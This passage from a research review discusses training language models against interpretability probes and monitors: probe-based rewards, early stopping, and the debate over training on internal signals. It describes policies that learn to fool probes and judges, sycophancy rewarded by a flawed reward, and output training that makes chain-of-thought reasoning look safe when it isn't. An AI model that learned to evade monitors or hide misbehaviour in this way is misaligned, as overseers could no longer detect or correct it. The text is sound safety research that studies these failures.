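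They then combined several changes in two other environments. In the first, patients asked medical questions and suggested a diagnosis, and the reward gave half marks for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. The original probe penalty did not reduce sycophancy. A lower threshold, easier problems and dropping flagged rollouts together cut it by 22.4 points compared with unmonitored training, to about the level of a policy trained without the faulty reward. Performance fell by 1.2 points.

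In the second environment, where policies padded biographies with invented facts, similar changes reduced the problem by only 9 points. The probe had detected 68% of the inventions in its own training data but about 30% of those that emerged during policy training, and changing how a probe is applied cannot make up for inventions it fails to detect.

### When there is no reliable check

All three of Yeung and Ramaswamy's designs need the checking program. Multiplication uses its score as a factor, and the other two use its score as the reward. The designs therefore don't apply as described to tasks without an exact check, yet Yeung and Ramaswamy recommend them especially for tasks such as dialogue or long-form writing, where a probe may be the only signal available. On tasks with an exact check, the probe added no clear gain in accuracy.

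A judge model can replace the program in the product, but the guarantee is weaker. If the judge and the probe each pass 10% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. But training pushes the policy towards that 1%, and the errors may not be independent, since both scorers can pass a wrong answer that is confident and well organised. Goodfire's hallucination training, which used a judge's conditions alongside its probes, shows that the combination can work, but not how much of the protection came from the judge.

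A developer can sometimes check a narrower property. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* first tests whether a generated practice task is valid. Its reward is

$$R(x) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{bad}} & \text{if task } x \text{ is invalid} \\ f(x) & \text{if task } x \text{ is valid} \end{cases}$$

where $r_{\text{bad}}$ is a fixed negative number and $f(x)$ is the probe's raw score, or logit. The check doesn't need to say how useful a task is, only whether anyone could use it. This stops a policy from earning high rewards with broken tasks, but the probe alone still ranks the valid ones, and a raw logit has no ceiling. It has no floor either. If a valid task's logit falls below $r_{\text{bad}}$, the policy would do better to write a broken one. Clipping the logit at both ends would prevent both problems, at the cost of treating all tasks beyond the limits alike.

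### More directions, or newer ones

Using several probes makes sense if they make different mistakes. Wong and colleagues found indirect support for this by simulating monitors that had the right answer but flipped it at random. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real probes and judges of similar or higher accuracy. The policy can learn which responses a real monitor misses, but it can't do this with random errors because they have no pattern. Adding more probes therefore helps little if they all miss the same responses.

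*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares one probe with sixteen. It sums the differentiated loss described earlier over the probes, so a token's activations must satisfy every probe for the loss to be zero.

Sixteen fixed probes failed just as one did, but when Libon and colleagues kept updating the probes, using more of them seemed to help. On MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with sixteen. The improvement over the original model is large, but the difference between one probe and sixteen is less certain because the test had only 100 prompts and the researchers used its results to choose which checkpoint to report.

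Updating a direction matters because training can move the trait to a different direction. Fel and colleagues showed this in an image model trained to distinguish land birds from water birds. In its training pictures, land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, so the model could classify them by background alone. They penalised the model for relying on the direction that represented the background. When that direction stayed fixed, the model began to represent the background along another one. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from about 85% to 95%.

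Both of these methods send gradients through the activations. Scoring with a frozen copy of the model avoids the problem. When Fel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reduce harmful answers, a difference-of-averages direction on a frozen copy led to less harm than continuously updated probes did, at the same level of general ability. The two setups differed in training method as well as scorer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. Still, it suggests that updating helps scorers that read the model being trained, and that not every reward of this kind needs it.

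Over prolonged training, frequent updating might also favour models whose traits no linear probe can detect, because each update removes the easiest way to exploit the direction. This didn't happen in Libon and colleagues' runs, where new probes fitted after training detected harmful text with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models.

### KL limits and early stopping

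A KL limit wouldn't have saved Yeung and Ramaswamy's two failed runs. KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but not whether the change was useful. They logged it in both runs. In run A, which started from the stronger model, the program's average score had fallen by about 5 points at a divergence of 0.10 and by about 19 points at 0.26. Run B had already lost 11 points at a divergence of 0.15. A limit of 0.05 might have prevented most of the damage to both, but it would have left little room to learn anything.

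Libon and colleagues apply the KL penalty only to benign exchanges, so the model can change freely on harmful requests while keeping its general abilities. However, neither the probe loss nor the KL penalty required a sensible answer to a harmful request, and the trained models often didn't give one. They refused outright in at most 1% of cases, but one model, asked how to make a bomb, gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other responses, particularly from Mistral, were disrupted text.

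Early stopping needs a measure of quality that training doesn't use. In run A, the probe's average was 0.12 below the program's at the start, level with it by about step 30 and 0.16 above it by step 40. A developer watching that gap could have stopped training before the collapse. A sample of rollouts is enough for this check. If people graded 200 responses at each checkpoint, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect run A's eventual 25-point fall but not the first few points of it. However, early stopping can only preserve gains already made, and these two runs had made almost none.

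For each harmfulness run, Libon and colleagues chose the checkpoint that complied least with harmful prompts among those that kept at least 95% of the original model's general ability. They then tested it on a separate set of harmful prompts. This procedure is sensible, but it still needs a trustworthy outside judge of harm as a second signal.

### Should internal signals be part of training at all?

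Some researchers object to every design in which an internal signal affects training, because developers may need the same tools to inspect the finished model. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should train only on a model's output, and not on any analysis of how the model produced it. In his view, training on the analysis teaches the model to defeat it, and developers then lose sight of misbehaviour when they most need to see it.

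Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), by its chief scientist Thomas McGrath, defends the opposite view. McGrath accepts that a model will learn to fool a probe if developers simply train through it, but argues that better designs exist and that a general ban would prevent anyone from finding them. In the main example, Goodfire ran probes on a frozen copy of the model during training, and the probes could still detect false claims in the trained policy afterward.

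McGrath's guiding principle is to avoid fighting gradient descent. For example, a model trained on mathematics written in pirate talk learns both the mathematics and the pirate talk. Blocking the pirate direction in the gradient fails in the end, because training on the data still rewards pirate talk and the model learns another way to represent it. A better method would let developers choose what the model learns from each example. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), which also favours using internal signals, explains the failure of simple probe losses in a similar way. Gradient descent rotates one representation because that is quicker than rebuilding a large circuit.

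The two sides agree that the crudest method can be exploited, but disagree about whether a more sophisticated one avoids the problem. A reply in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) argues that choosing what a model learns would be safe only if developers could identify and understand every component of the update. They can't, so training pressure moves into the parts they don't understand. The argument is especially strong for steering directions, since a single direction describes only one dimension out of thousands. It is weaker when honest behaviour is also the easiest way to earn the reward, because the model is then under less pressure to find another way.

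To keep an independent test, McGrath proposes that developers train with tools that need little compute, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, and reserve more compute-intensive ones for a thorough examination before release. The reserved tools might include models that answer questions about another model's activations and automated agents that investigate the model at length. McGrath concedes that many current tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent things, which limits how independent they can be.

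There is some evidence that keeping a test out of the reward doesn't necessarily make it independent. In Wong and colleagues' coding runs, the judge used in training became 43 points less accurate as the policy learned to evade it. Three other judges not used in training lost 30 to 34 points on the same responses. These were language models reading text with the same prompt, so tools that read activations in different ways might have less in common.

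Defenders can cite the new probes that worked after training, in Libon and colleagues' models and in most of Fel and colleagues' settings. Fel and colleagues also show that the result of a test depends on the type of probe and the layer it reads. After they erased background information from one layer of the bird classifier, a newly fitted linear probe at that layer scored an AUC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes worked again two layers later. An auditor using only the linear probe at the edited layer would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

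However, fitting a new probe requires labelled examples, so it shows only that a known trait is still readable. This seems to be the main point of disagreement, because critics worry most about misbehaviour that a model has learned to hide and for which nobody has labels. None of these experiments tests that case.

Following the rule against training on internal signals may not keep those signals reliable either. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) found that when models reason in text before answering, penalising only the final output can still make the reasoning look safe when it isn't. Habits learned for the output can spread to the reasoning. Innocent-looking reasoning also makes an acceptable output more likely, so training reinforces that reasoning along with the output. Fixed probes can also lose accuracy during training that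 never uses them, as the coding experiment in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* showed.

Developers may also break the rule by accident. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the safety organisation Redwood Research describes technical errors that exposed the written reasoning of several Claude models to the training signal. One of these errors went unnoticed for a long time.

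Critics can fairly reply that accidental or indirect pressure is a reason to take more care, and that deliberate pressure would probably be worse. Defenders answer that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that internal measurements aren't obviously more fragile than other stand-ins. The critics' best response is that developers can still check the reasoning or the activations if training makes the outputs unreliable as evidence, but have nothing further back to check if it makes the activations unreliable. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively favours using such signals more, while accepting that they also push towards hidden misbehaviour.

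For the most capable models, the practical disagreement is smaller than it sounds. McGrath calls all the proposed ways to preserve an independent test hypothetical, and wants extensive trials before any of them is used to train a leading model. That is compatible with running small experiments now, where spoiling a probe does little harm and someone can check the answers.
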